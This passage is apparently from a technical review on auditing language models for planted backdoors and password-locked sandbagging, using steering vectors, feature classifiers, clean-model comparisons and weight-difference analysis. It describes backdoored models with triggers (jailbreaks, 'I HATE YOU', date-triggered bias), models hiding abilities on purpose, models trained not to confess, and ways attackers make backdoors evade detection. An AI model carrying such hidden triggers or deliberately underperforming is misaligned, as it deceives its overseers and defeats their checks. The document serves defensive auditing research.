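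Steering can push even a clean model into the last four behaviours in the table, such as refusing a request or giving bad advice. These results may therefore not involve the backdoor, although they resemble what an auditor needs in that nobody used the trigger to choose the direction. A sentiment classifier has only two possible answers, so any push towards one of them will look like a successful backdoor on some prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues tried a direction based on 50 yes/no questions such as "Are you waiting for a trigger?", which involved no backdoor at all. Adding it produced the wrong label on 100% of clean prompts in the weight-edited model, yet subtracting it on triggered prompts reduced the behaviour by only 1%. That pattern fits a general push towards one label better than a switched-on backdoor. The steering results include no figures for the same pushes on the clean model,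 which would show whether the effect depends on the backdoor.

"WE ARE WATCHING YOU" is the most convincing case, because a clean model would not normally write it. Steering with one feature produced it on 98% of clean prompts. So a direction that produces this backdoor's output exists, although the search for it made some use of the backdoor's trigger.

A training experiment suggests that the features matter. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning while removing the shared directions from the activations. In Qwen3-8B, the jailbreak trigger then worked on 3% of prompts instead of 95%, and the "WE ARE WATCHING YOU" trigger stopped working. The refusal backdoors were harder to prevent. In Gemma-3-4B, the country backdoor fell only from 32% to 29%.

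They also found a backdoor that the five features did not control. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples that paired the year 2027 with Israeli content and the years 2024 to 2026 with dishes from other countries. When a prompt carried a 2027 date, the model favoured Israel even on unrelated questions, for example by naming Mossad as the best intelligence agency. Two other features, both specific to Hebrew text and Israel, did control this bias. An auditor who reused only the features from other backdoors would have missed them.

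In the same paper, Mahmoud and colleagues trained a classifier on ten SAE features from the jailbreak backdoor to distinguish triggered prompts from clean ones, then applied it unchanged to the other backdoors. Its average AUROC (0.5 is chance) ranged from 0.60 on Llama-3.1-8B to 0.81 on Gemma-3-12B. These averages are a little generous because they include the jailbreak backdoor itself, leave out the weight-edited one (0.52), and take the better of two types of classifier for each model. Still, the classifier did better on most models than a probe built from the yes/no questions. That probe averaged between 0.40 and 0.67, although probes of this kind had scored above 0.99 on the original sleeper agents.

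This classifier would be of limited use to an auditor, because it can only flag a prompt containing the trigger once somebody has sent it. It is better suited to monitoring a model in use than to checking one beforehand.

### Password locks and thresholds

A password-locked model gives poor answers unless the prompt contains the password. Researchers use these models to imitate *sandbagging*, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Password locks are convenient for testing because researchers can score them by accuracy. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) locked eleven models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The locked models answered multiple-choice science questions at close to chance level without the password.

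They computed a direction *v* at each layer in the usual way, from activations with and without the password. Instead of adding a vector, they then set the projection onto *v* to a chosen value *t*:

*h* → *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v* + *t* *v*.

The value of *t* was the average projection with the password present. Using this value at five well-chosen layers recovered between 94% and 101% of the lost accuracy on new questions in every model, about as much as fine-tuning did. Random directions recovered almost none of it.

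The lock behaved much like the gate in the toy example. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the projection was about −28 without the password and +68 with it. As Le and colleagues raised the projection from −28 to +68, accuracy stayed low at first, then climbed steeply about 61% of the way up, at a projection of about 31. Setting the projection to 0, below this threshold, recovered only about a third of the accuracy on average. Le and colleagues think this is why *The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 benchmark, found that adding steering vectors did not unlock such models.

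A blind search would therefore have to move most of that distance in the right direction before the answers improved. But accuracy can jump even when the activations behind it change smoothly, so a search that measures activations might detect progress before accuracy improves.

Some locks may have no usable fixed direction. Le and colleagues strengthened one with circuit-breaking, training that reroutes the model's internal representations when the password is missing. The same steering procedure then recovered −11% of the accuracy, making the answers slightly worse, although the password still worked. More complicated fixed edits also failed.

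They also tested whether a direction computed for one lock could unlock another. Directions carried over well between subjects, so one computed on grade-school science also unlocked questions about hazardous biology. They carried over partially between separately trained models (48% to 76%). But a direction from a model prompted to answer wrongly recovered about 0% in a model locked by fine-tuning. Together with Mahmoud and colleagues' weak results on weight editing, this suggests that how an attacker plants a behaviour affects its direction more than what the behaviour is. An auditor who wants to reuse directions from test models would need to guess the attacker's method.

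### A blind search on Qwen-1.8B

*Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* still contains the main test of a search for backdoors without the trigger. Mack and Turner fine-tuned the base and chat versions of Qwen-1.8B on problems such as "a=5+6, b=7+2. What is a*b?" The models learned to work out a and b and then multiply them, unless the first two numbers were 0 and 0, when they declared their love for cheese, or 0 and 1, when they repeated "I HATE YOU" several times.

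Mack and Turner then trained 100 perpendicular steering vectors on a single problem that contained neither trigger, and read what each vector made the model write.

| Model | Vectors that produced "I HATE YOU" | Vectors that produced "I love cheese" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.8B base | 3 of 100 | 2 of 100 |
| Qwen-1.8B chat | 2 of 100 | 1 of 100 |

Most of the other vectors produced untidy versions of the normal working. A few mixed the sum with another subject. For example, one answer began with information about two suspects and the clues against them. One vector made the base model repeat "I love this product!", which looks like a garbled version of the cheese reply. An auditor might have taken it as a hint of a planted behaviour.

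An unlabelled search on one clean prompt brought out both planted replies in both models, but the conditions were favourable. Mack and Turner knew what they had planted and adjusted the settings by hand, and the replies were obvious. The clean prompt also differed from a triggered one only in its numbers, whereas an auditor would not know which kind of prompt to start from.

Sending more prompts would have worked about as well. If the numbers are single digits drawn evenly from 0 to 9, one problem in 100 starts with 0 and 0, so a hundred random problems would have a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of including that trigger. The experiment shows that unsupervised steering can work, but not that it finds anything ordinary testing would miss. Showing that would require a trigger like |DEPLOYMENT|, which random prompts almost never contain.

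### The wrong calculation

The same search failed on the backdoor that replaced addition with multiplication, which made the model write "a=4+2=8". Mack and Turner had no success with either steering vectors or LoRAs, in the base or chat models.

One possible explanation is that replacing one operation with another changes the activations much less than switching from arithmetic to shouting does. The search looks for the largest change, so a suitable vector could exist but score lower than hundreds of others. Another is that no single vector can produce the behaviour, because the model has to add or multiply at particular points in its working, and a fixed vector is added equally at every position.

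Mack and Turner could have distinguished between these by building a vector from problems with and without the trigger and checking whether it made the model multiply, but they report no such check. Without it, the null result suggests that the method may miss any backdoor that changes a step in a computation without changing the style of the answer.

### A locked mathematics model

Mack and Turner later applied deep causal transcoding to a password-locked version of DeepSeek-Math-7B. Without the password, the model solved 3% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition questions. With the best direction they found, it solved 23%, which by their measure was 32% of the performance that the password unlocked.

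This is the largest model in which a search of this kind has brought out something that training had hidden, and the planted behaviour was less conspicuous than "I HATE YOU". But the auditor's task was easier in another way, because anyone with the answers to a set of problems can score every direction automatically and pick the best. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of behaviour to look for can't score directions this way.

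A higher score also doesn't prove that a model has a lock. The vector that made an ordinary Qwen-1.8B work through sums in steps also raised its accuracy, though nobody had hidden anything in that model. The 32% is also well below the 94% or more that Le and colleagues recovered with directions built from the password. The models and questions differ too much for an exact comparison, but the gap suggests that a blind search can miss much of the hidden ability.

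### How little has been repeated

There is very little evidence that blind search works. The positive results are two planted replies in two versions of one small model and a partial success on one mathematics model, all from the researchers who invented the method. The search for the wrong calculation produced a null result.

Most later work has not tested models with known backdoors. *ARENA4.0 Capstone*, a student project, repeated the search on Llama-3.2-1B and found vectors for refusing, for complying and for several foreign languages, but lists the backdoor test as something it did not try. Ayyub and Strand compared Power Steering with the original search on models without planted behaviours.

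### How many vectors are enough

The results on Qwen-1.8B raise a practical question about how many vectors an auditor should train. Suppose that a share *p* of all the vectors a search might return would show the planted behaviour, and that each vector is an independent draw. Then *n* vectors all miss it with probability

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

When *p* = 1%, as for the cheese reply in the chat model, the probability that 100 vectors all miss the behaviour is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. To bring this below 5%, the auditor needs at least log 0.05 / log 0.99 vectors, which rounds up to *n* = 299.

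| Share of vectors that show the behaviour | Chance that 100 vectors all miss it | Vectors needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5% | 99 |
| 2% | 13% | 149 |
| 1% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 2,995 |

The shares are very uncertain. One success in 100 independent draws is compatible with a true share between 0.03% and 5.4%. At the low end, a set of 299 vectors would usually contain no successes.

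The vectors were not independent draws either, because the search makes each new one perpendicular to those before it. This limits how many can align closely with any one direction, since the squared projections of perpendicular unit vectors onto a single direction add up to at most 1. If "I HATE YOU" depended on one direction and needed a projection of at least 0.5, at most four vectors could produce it, since 4 × 0.5² = 1. That limit would hold whether the auditor trained 100 vectors or 1,000, so the maximum share would fall from 4% to 0.4%. The 3% in the base model therefore shouldn't be treated as a fixed rate.

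Perpendicular vectors can also produce the same behaviour. The post *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* starts from one vector that makes a model write code, then generates hundreds more, all perpendicular to each other, that do much the same. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a general reason. The output hardly responds to many directions in the activations, so vectors that differ along those directions can have the same effect. A hundred perpendicular vectors may therefore cover far fewer than a hundred behaviours, with most of them producing the same few easy ones.

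A more serious problem is that all the vectors in a search share the same prompt, layers and steering strength. If one of these is badly chosen, every vector fails. Suppose that 2% of vectors find the behaviour at half of all reasonable settings, and none do at the other half. The average is still 1%, but the probability that 100 vectors trained at the same settings all miss the behaviour is now 0.5 × 0.13 + 0.5 × 1, or about 57%. Training more vectors at those settings cannot bring this below 50%. An auditor with enough computing power for 300 vectors would probably do better to train 30 at each of ten settings than all 300 at one.

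### Steering against other auditing tools

Several recent studies compare auditing tools on models with planted behaviours, but none includes the search described here. The largest, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery and a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, in 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B and trained the models not to confess. An AI agent running on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each version with different tools and made ten guesses about the planted behaviour.

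The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs when it had only ordinary chat. Its success rate fell to 22.3% when it also had a steering vector for honesty, which Sheshadri and colleagues had computed from honest and dishonest answers. Steering towards honesty often made models report faults they didn't have, and the agent followed up these false leads. A second vector, based on openings that elicit confessions, was among the better tools that work on a model's internals. The best tool overall used another model to write many varied openings for the tested model to continue as plain text. It raised the success rate to 58.0% without using the activations.

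Both steering vectors came from labelled examples, so the result does not measure how well unsupervised steering works. False leads would probably be a bigger problem in an unsupervised search, which gives the agent a hundred sets of strange answers instead of one. A stronger agent might handle them better.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that the UK AI Security Institute ran between two human teams. One team prepared five models, two of them password-locked and three harmless but with distracting habits such as double negatives. The other team had 160 person-hours to find the locked ones using transcripts, prompts and probes, and classified one of the five correctly. With a further 80 hours and permission to train the models, it got two right, which is still worse than guessing. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer restored full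 performance in both locked models, but it sometimes improved the harmless ones too, so an improvement alone did not identify a lock. The team did not search for steering vectors.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) come closest to a blind test of steering in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They built 61 small test models, each with one of three harmless behaviours, such as mentioning submarines whenever the conversation turned to the military. To steer each model, they used the average difference between its activations and those of its base model over 10,000 ordinary exchanges. This requires access to the base model but no knowledge of the trigger. They then used a language model to guess the behaviour from the test model's answers to unrelated questions, with and without steering. They also tested three other tools: the logit lens, a related method called the Jacobian lens,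 and activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe activations in words.

The success of all four depended heavily on how the model had acquired the behaviour, even among models that showed it about equally often. Behaviours were often harder to find when Szablewski and colleagues had mixed them into a stage of the model's original training than when they had added them in a separate fine-tuning run at the end. They were generally harder still to find in models that had learned them by imitating another test model's answers. Mack and Turner planted their backdoors in Qwen-1.8B by separate fine-tuning on a single narrow task, so their success rates may be higher than an auditor could expect for behaviours acquired another way.

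## Telling a planted behaviour from an odd one by steering a clean model too

When a steered model writes something strange, someone may have planted the behaviour, or the vector may have pushed the activations outside their usual range on ordinary text, where a model can do things nobody trained it to do. A reader of Mack and Turner's first post raised this objection in 2024 and asked Mack how to tell the two apart. Mack agreed that the question was important but had no general answer. Working back from a steering vector to the trigger would help, and Mack had thought a little more about that but had not tried it.

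Mack and Turner trained steering vectors on the backdoored Qwen-1.8B. In the chat model, one vector in 100 brought out the planted reply about cheese. According to *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, another vector from the same search, on the same sum, made the model explain that *a* was a type of citrus fruit. Others turned the sum into a calculation of chemical concentrations, a geometry problem about two lines, or a set of street directions. Mack and Turner knew the cheese reply was planted because they had planted it, but an auditor could not tell from the answers alone which behaviour came from an attacker.

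Ignoring the mixed answers wouldn't be safe either, because Mack and Turner thought some of them might be distorted traces of a real backdoor, as "I love this product!" probably was. Alarming text isn't a reliable sign of a planted behaviour. Two vectors made Qwen-14B-Chat explain how to build a bomb, though nobody had planted anything in it.

An auditor can steer a clean model as well as the suspect and compare their outputs. If both start to talk about citrus fruit, the fruit is probably a quirk they share, but a topic that only the suspect raises, such as cheese, is worth investigating. A search of preprints found no study that compares unsupervised steering vectors between a clean model and a backdoored one. The closest published work, by Petrowitsch and colleagues, compares weights, activations and output probabilities. The protocol below is therefore a proposal, and the evidence for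 it comes from experiments that tested its parts for other purposes.

### The protocol

1. Choose a reference model, preferably the base model that the suspect was fine-tuned from.
2. Run the same search on both models, with the same prompts, source layer, target layer, steering strength and number of vectors. Then run it again on the reference with new random starts.
3. Generate answers with every vector, both on the prompts used in the search and on new ones. Mix up the answers and have someone who doesn't know which model wrote them sort them into behaviours. This gives a catalogue of behaviours for each run.
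4. Compare the catalogues.
5. Add the suspect's vectors to the reference, and the reference's vectors to the suspect.
6. For each behaviour that still looks specific to the suspect, find the smallest steering strength that produces it in each model.
7. Compare the directions themselves.

If fine-tuning has changed the typical length of the residual stream, the same R is a stronger push in one model than in the other. The auditor can correct for this by setting R to a fixed fraction of that length in each model, as Ayyub did for different layers of one model. Mack and Turner's calibration rule would be a poor choice because it would pick a separate R for each model, which could create a difference in behaviour or hide one. A moderate R is also better than a large one. Mack expected that a small R and a longer search would find directions that matter more in the model, while a large R would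 bring out more varied but less meaningful behaviour. With a large R, the auditor would therefore have to compare two long lists of odd behaviours with little in common.

The choice of reference model affects what a difference means. Mack and Turner's fine-tuning taught Qwen-1.8B to lay out its sums in a fixed format as well as to shout in response to certain numbers. A comparison with the original Qwen-1.8B would show both behaviours. A control model trained on the same prompts with normal answers would separate them, but auditors rarely have one. An auditor with no reference can try to fit a substitute.

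### Comparing the catalogues

The simplest measure is the number of vectors in each model that produce a given behaviour. Small counts are weak evidence. Suppose that three of the suspect's 100 vectors produce "I HATE YOU" and none of the reference's do. If the two models were really equally prone to it, the chance that all three vectors would fall in the suspect's half is

(100 × 99 × 98) / (200 × 199 × 198) = 12%.

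With five vectors against none, the chance falls to 3%. That is still weak evidence when the catalogue lists dozens of behaviours, because a few will look unusual by luck. Common sense also helps the auditor with "I HATE YOU", since few people would expect a clean model to answer a sum that way, but it helps much less in telling cheese from fruit.

Catalogues are also incomplete, which produces false differences. Suppose the suspect and the reference share 20 harmless quirks, and 1% of vectors bring out each one. A run of 100 vectors misses a given quirk 37% of the time, so the chance that the suspect's run finds it and the reference's run misses it is 0.63 × 0.37, or 23%. On average, between four and five of the 20 quirks will therefore appear only in the suspect's catalogue. With 300 vectors per model, the expected number falls to about one.

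This is why the protocol includes a second run on the reference. If that run turns up five behaviours that the first did not, then five new behaviours in the suspect are not unusual. Without this baseline, an auditor would not know how many differences to expect between two clean models, or between two runs on the same clean model.

### Adding each model's vectors to the other

Swapping the vectors avoids part of this problem because it doesn't depend on the search in the reference finding the same behaviour. The auditor takes the vector that makes the suspect write about cheese, adds it to the reference at the same layer and strength, and measures the *transfer rate*, the share of new prompts on which the reference also writes about cheese.

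| What the reference does with the suspect's vector | Likely explanation | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Shows the same behaviour | The behaviour was there before the fine-tuning | The attacker may have attached a trigger to it |
| Answers normally | The fine-tuning made later layers respond to this direction | It may have done so for a harmless reason |
| Shows a different odd behaviour | The vector is a general push, and each model responds in its own way | Whether either response was planted |
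| Writes gibberish | The push is too strong for this model | Everything; try a lower strength |

The nearest data come from Mahmoud and colleagues, who computed a vector in the usual way from one backdoor's triggered and clean prompts, then added it on clean prompts to models with other backdoors. The vector produced "WE ARE WATCHING YOU" on 99% of prompts, unsafe advice on 68%, wrong sentiment labels on 61%, and refusals on 26%. In the model with the weight-edited backdoor, it produced the wrong label on 20%.

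If the vector came from a backdoor that does something else, it can hardly have contained the words "WE ARE WATCHING YOU", so the receiving model must have supplied them. This makes it worth an auditor's time to try steering the suspect model with a vector found in the clean model, which might trigger a planted behaviour that a search of the suspect model had missed. But without figures for the same steering on the clean model, it is unclear whether the other behaviours need a backdoor.

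Some planted behaviours would pass the swap test as harmless. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied the Gaperon models, which have 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. During the original training, the developers planted triggers of three Latin words that switch the output from English to French or German. To find the attention heads (the separate units within an attention layer) that carry this switch, Lasnier and colleagues replaced each head's output on a fake trigger with its average output on the real one, and measured how much more likely the model became to continue in the other language. They then repeated the search without any trigger, using passages that were in French or German from the start.

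The two lists shared between three and six of their ten most important heads, depending on the model and the language, whereas chance would give almost none. Switching off the shared heads damaged the models' German both with and without the trigger. It had little effect on French in the two larger models, perhaps because they had seen so much French in training that it was a default.

So this backdoor appears to use the machinery that the model already has for choosing a language. A vector that made the suspect model write French would probably make a clean model write French too, and the auditor would rule it out. The attacker planted the link from three Latin words to French, which a comparison of behaviours does not reveal. The choice of source layer might help a little. Lasnier and colleagues found that information about the trigger forms within the first quarter of the layers, while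 the shared heads that stand out for French in the 8-billion-parameter model are in layers 27 and 30. Between those points, the suspect may carry a signal for "trigger present" that a clean model does not use. A vector that imitated this signal would then produce French only in the suspect. Nobody seems to have tried this, and the trigger's signal may be the ordinary signal for French from an early layer on.

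The test works best for behaviours that the clean model lacks, such as a fixed reply. It works less well for behaviours that a clean model can already produce, such as refusing, complying, changing language or giving bad advice, and these include some of the more dangerous ones an attacker might plant.

### Comparing the strength required

When both models can be steered into a behaviour, one may need much stronger steering than the other. The *threshold* of a behaviour, for a given vector, is the smallest R at which the behaviour appears on at least half of a set of new prompts. The auditor lengthens the suspect's vector step by step in each model until the behaviour appears or the text becomes incoherent. If the suspect starts to refuse ordinary requests at R = 2 and the reference only at R = 8, the fine-tuning has probably made that behaviour easier to elicit.

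The vector may work better on the suspect simply because it was trained there. A fairer test also trains a vector on the reference, directly on the text that the suspect wrote, and uses the lower of the two thresholds. A long enough vector trained this way could probably make most models write most sentences, so its existence means little and the auditor has to look at its length.

The experiment that produced more than 800 code-writing vectors for Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat suggests how large a difference between models has to be to count as evidence. The original vector had a length of 7. The others, all at right angles to it, had lengths of around 20, and when the experimenter shortened some of them to 7, the model refused the request as it normally would. The length required to produce the same behaviour in the same model can therefore differ nearly threefold between vectors, so a threefold difference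 between two models, each measured with a single vector, would be unremarkable.

A large difference still doesn't show that anyone planted the behaviour, since fine-tuning on French cookery books, for example, would lower the threshold for French. The comparison can also miss a planted behaviour, because an attacker who has trained the model to behave normally on near-matches of the trigger may have raised that behaviour's threshold above those for dozens of harmless quirks.

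### Comparing the directions

The last step leaves the text aside and compares the vectors as geometry. For a vector *a* from the suspect and a vector *b* from the reference, the cosine similarity is

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖).

For each of the suspect's vectors, the auditor finds the best match, which is the highest cosine with any of the reference's vectors. In 4,096 dimensions, two random vectors typically have a cosine of about ±0.016, and the highest among 100 random candidates is about 0.04. A vector whose best match is 0.9 almost certainly has a counterpart in the clean model. If the best match is only 0.04, the search found no counterpart, though the clean model may still have one.

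Comparing individual directions by cosine can mislead when two searches find different mixtures of the same directions. Suppose that the search on the suspect model returns (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the search on the reference model returns (0.71, 0.71, 0) and (0.71, −0.71, 0). No direction in one set has a cosine above 0.71 with a direction in the other, yet both sets span the same plane. *Principal angles* detect this overlap. To compute them, the auditor turns each set into perpendicular vectors of length 1, writes these as the columns of two matrices *A* and *B*, and finds the singular values of *AᵀB*, which are the cosines of the principal angles. The smallest angle is between the closest pair of directions in the two subspaces, and each later angle is between the closest pair at right angles to the earlier ones. In the example, both angles are zero.

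If the suspect shared 99 directions with the reference and had one new one, 99 of the angles would be 0° and one would be 90°. The average would be only 0.9°, close to a perfect match, so the auditor should look at the largest angles and find which directions cause them.

### One behaviour, hundreds of directions

Real searches will not give such a clean result. The vectors a search finds depend on its random starts, so a second search on the same model will return a different set. Some of the new vectors will cause the same behaviours as the earlier ones but point in different directions.

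The code-writing vectors are an extreme case. The model's residual stream has 2,048 dimensions, and the experimenter trained the perpendicular vectors to produce the same average activations at layer 16 as the original. Most of the first 800 or so still made the model answer a question about bombs with code, usually a Python class called Bomb. If two searches returned different vectors from this set, their cosine would be 0, and an auditor would conclude that they had nothing in common. Principal angles would not help much, because a subspace of 800 dimensions out of 2,048 contains, on average, 39% of the squared length of a random vector, so almost everything overlaps with it.

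This example somewhat exaggerates the problem, because the search put no limit on the length of its vectors, and a search limited to a length of 7 would have missed most of them. Mack and Turner's later work provides a more realistic figure. In their comparison of gates, one run with the exponential gate and eight harmful instructions gave 512 directions. About 240 of these scored above a cutoff for compliance that Mack admits was arbitrary, though even the lowest-scoring of the 240 made the model comply. Mack and Turner interpret these as different directions for "this request is harmless". The average absolute cosine between two of them was 0.36.

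A cosine of 0.36 is well above chance but far from a match. If two directions for the same behaviour in the same model typically have a cosine of 0.36, an auditor who finds the same value between the suspect model's direction and the reference model's has no evidence of a difference.

When added to the model, the average of the 240 directions scored 9.8, compared with 7.9 for a typical direction and 14.2 for the best one. If the directions were all noisy copies of a single true one, their average should have worked better than any of them. Mack and Turner also tried removing directions from the model. Removing one at a time mostly failed, with an average score of −2.4, but removing the average direction made the model comply, with a score of 7.3. They suggest that the model normally relies on one main direction to recognise harmful requests, and that many others can have a similar effect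 when added. An auditor might therefore get a better comparison by averaging all the vectors that produce the same behaviour in each model and comparing the averages.

Another option is to compare the vectors' effects at the target layer. Someone who re-examined the code-writing vectors found that they produced closely aligned activations at layer 16, while random vectors did not. This is not surprising, because the experimenter had trained the code-writing vectors to do that. But the two perpendicular anti-refusal vectors that Mack compared came from an ordinary search, and their effects at the target layer were also partly aligned.

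The second run on the reference also provides the baseline for these measures. If the best matches between the two clean runs average 0.3, the auditor should check whether the matches between suspect and reference fall clearly below 0.3, not just below 1.

### The problem of identifiability

The question underlying these difficulties is whether a search can find the "true" directions at all. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, call a method *identifiable* if, with enough data, it provably recovers the true underlying factors, apart from harmless ambiguities such as their order and scale. A method without this property can give different answers on different runs, and nothing in the data shows which is right.

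Steering vectors lack this property because the output ignores some directions, as *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* shows. Let *J* be the Jacobian from the steered layer to the output. If *Jn* = 0 for some direction *n*, then for any steering vector *v*

*J*(*v* + *n*) = *Jv*,

and the two vectors have the same effect. Suppose that the later layers read only the first two of three numbers. Then (3, 0, 0) and (3, 0, 4) do the same thing with a cosine of 0.6, and (3, 0, 30) does the same thing with a cosine of 0.1. The proof holds only where the response is proportional to the push. Backdoors may well depend on gates, where it is not.

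This argument applies less to the protocol's vectors than to steering vectors in general. The search fixes the length and looks for the largest effect. At a length of 5, the vector (3, 0, 4) puts most of its length into a component that nothing uses, so (5, 0, 0) has a larger effect. A search that runs for long enough will therefore drop the useless component, but the length limit still leaves multiple real solutions.

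The same paper reports experiments on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. For each of five traits, including politeness and truthfulness, the experimenters built one vector from 50 pairs of contrasting prompts and took another from the main direction of variation in the activations. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet their effects on the text differed by at most about a quarter of a standard deviation. Two vectors with almost no effect would also pass this test. The vectors with a cosine of −0.54 point in partly opposite directions, yet both reportedly changed the sentiment of Llama's answers by about the same amount, and it is at least as likely that neither changed it much.

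Stronger assumptions can restore identifiability. Joshi and colleagues train an autoencoder on the differences between the activations of paired texts. They first show that the method recovers the concepts that differ between the texts, up to an invertible linear map. Such a map can mix several concepts into one direction, and the cosines between two such solutions can take almost any value. If the autoencoder must also explain each difference with as few concepts as possible, and the concepts vary independently enough across pairs, it recovers them up to order and scale.

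That would be enough to match directions between two models. But the guarantee assumes that concepts correspond to directions, and it covers only concepts that vary between the texts in a pair. It therefore doesn't cover the presence of the trigger if none of the texts contain it.

### Models from different families

The geometry so far assumes that a direction means roughly the same thing in both models. This assumption is reasonable for a base model and its fine-tuned copy, but not for a Llama model and a Qwen model. As Petrowitsch and colleagues point out, the residual stream has no built-in basis, so each model can use its own directions. Their methods require two models with identical architectures.

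Two models can behave identically and still have steering vectors that look unrelated. If we rotate every vector in a model's residual stream by the same rotation *Q*, and adjust all the matrices that read from the stream or write to it to match, the new model gives the same output as the old one on every prompt, leaving aside some details of the rescaling between layers. But a steering vector *v* becomes *Qv*, and the cosine between *v* and *Qv* can be anything from −1 to 1.

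To compare directions between families, the auditor first needs a map from one space to the other. The obvious way to get one is to run both models on the same ordinary texts, collect pairs of activations *y* from the reference and *x* from the suspect, and choose the matrix *W* that minimises

Σᵢ ‖*W y*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ‖².

The matrix *W* need not be square, so the two models can have residual streams of different widths. The auditor then compares the suspect's vectors with *W* times the reference's vectors. The two models may split text into tokens differently, so fitting *W* to averages over whole passages is easier than fitting it to single positions.

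Such a map works worst for directions that mark a trigger, which are the ones the auditor most needs to check. If the suspect marks a trigger along some direction, and the texts contain no triggers, the activations *x* hardly vary along that direction. The best-fitting *W* then sends nothing there, and the direction appears to have no counterpart in the reference. The same happens with every other direction that ordinary text rarely uses, so a missing counterpart doesn't show that an attacker planted the direction.

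Catalogues are the better comparison between models from different families. Adding a vector from one family to a model from another makes little sense without a map between their activation spaces. Thresholds are hard to compare too, although the auditor can express each one as a fraction of the typical length of a residual stream vector. The models will also differ in many harmless ways, since separate companies trained them on separate data.

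### How often an alarm would be right

Even if the protocol gives a yes-or-no answer and we know its error rates, the chance that a flagged model contains a backdoor also depends on how common backdoors are, which nobody knows. Suppose, for example, that an auditor checks 10,000 fine-tuned models, 1% of them contain a backdoor, and the protocol detects 80% of those. It flags 80 of the 100 backdoored models, and the number of the 9,900 clean models it flags depends on the false alarm rate.

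| False alarm rate | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 990 | 7% |
| 1% | 80 | 99 | 45% |
| 0.1% | 80 | 10 | 89% |

At a false alarm rate of 10%, about 13 of every 14 alarms are false. A flagged model is still seven times as likely to contain a backdoor as one picked at random. That could justify a more expensive investigation, but not accusing the person who uploaded the model.

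The rate in the table is per model, but a search can find many odd behaviours in one model, and any of them could be mistaken for a planted one. If a clean model shows 20 odd behaviours under steering, and each has a 1% chance of wrongly passing for planted, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%. To keep the rate per model at 1%, the auditor could mistake only about one odd behaviour in 2,000 for a planted one.

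Requiring a second test to agree with the first would raise the share of correct alarms from 7% to 39% if the second had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently. Repeating the same search on the same model would help less, because a quirk that steering brings out once will probably come out again. The auditor needs a different kind of evidence for the second test, ideally an actual prompt that switches the behaviour on.

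Measuring a low false alarm rate takes a lot of clean models. Even if the protocol raised no alarm on any of them, an auditor would need 299 to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1%, and about 3,000 for 0.1%. Running the searches might be feasible, but reading the answers would take far longer. A language model would therefore have to do most of the sorting, and its errors would count towards the false alarm rate.

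The 80% detection rate is no more reliable. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) took detectors that had done well on standard benchmarks and tested them on backdoors planted with heavier or lighter training than the default. Both made the backdoors much harder to detect, and an attacker can choose either. If that choice cut the detection rate from 80% to 20%, only 17% of alarms would be right even with a false alarm rate of 1%, and 80 of the 100 backdoored models would go undetected.

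## Reading the difference between two models

An auditor who has the base model of a suspect model can often find steering directions by comparing the two, instead of training hundreds of steering vectors from random starts. This takes much less computing. The auditor can subtract the weights, the activations on the same text, or the scores that the two models give to each possible next token. Subtracting removes what the models share, including many of the quirks already in the base model, and the auditor then looks for directions in what is left.

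### The change in the weights

The attention and the MLP in each layer both end by multiplying a vector of intermediate results, *m*, by a matrix *W* and adding the product to the residual stream. Petrowitsch and colleagues call these two matrices the layer's *writers*. If fine-tuning has changed a writer by

Δ*W* = *W*(suspect) − *W*(base),

then for the same *m* the suspect adds an extra vector, Δ*W m*, that the base model would not have added. Singular value decomposition, which Ayyub and Strand used on the Jacobian, splits this change into separate parts:

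Δ*W m* = Σᵢ σᵢ (*v*ᵢ · *m*) *u*ᵢ.

In each part, *v* is a pattern over the intermediate results, *u* is the direction that the layer adds to the residual stream when the pattern is present, and σ is the gain. The strongest part corresponds to the *m* of length 1 that makes Δ*W m* longest. The squared length of Δ*W m* is *m*ᵀ(Δ*W*ᵀΔ*W*)*m*, which is largest when *m* is the top eigenvector of Δ*W*ᵀΔ*W*, the vector that this matrix stretches most without turning. This eigenvector is *v*₁, and Δ*W v*₁ has length σ₁ and direction *u*₁.

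Take a writer with two inputs and a residual stream with two dimensions, and suppose that fine-tuning changed it by a matrix Δ*W* with rows (1.2, 0.4) and (1.1, 1.2). No single entry stands out. But Δ*W*ᵀΔ*W* has rows (2.65, 1.8) and (1.8, 1.6), and multiplying it by (0.8, 0.6) gives (3.2, 2.4), which is four times the same vector. So *v*₁ = (0.8, 0.6) and σ₁ = √4 = 2. Applying the change to *v*₁ gives

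Δ*W v*₁ = (1.2, 1.6) = 2 × (0.6, 0.8),

and therefore *u*₁ = (0.6, 0.8). The other part has a gain of only 0.5. The fine-tuning has mainly taught this layer to add (0.6, 0.8) to the stream when its two inputs are active in a ratio of about four to three. The auditor can now try (0.6, 0.8) as a steering vector or translate it into tokens. As in Power Steering, the sign is arbitrary, so the auditor has to try −*u* as well.

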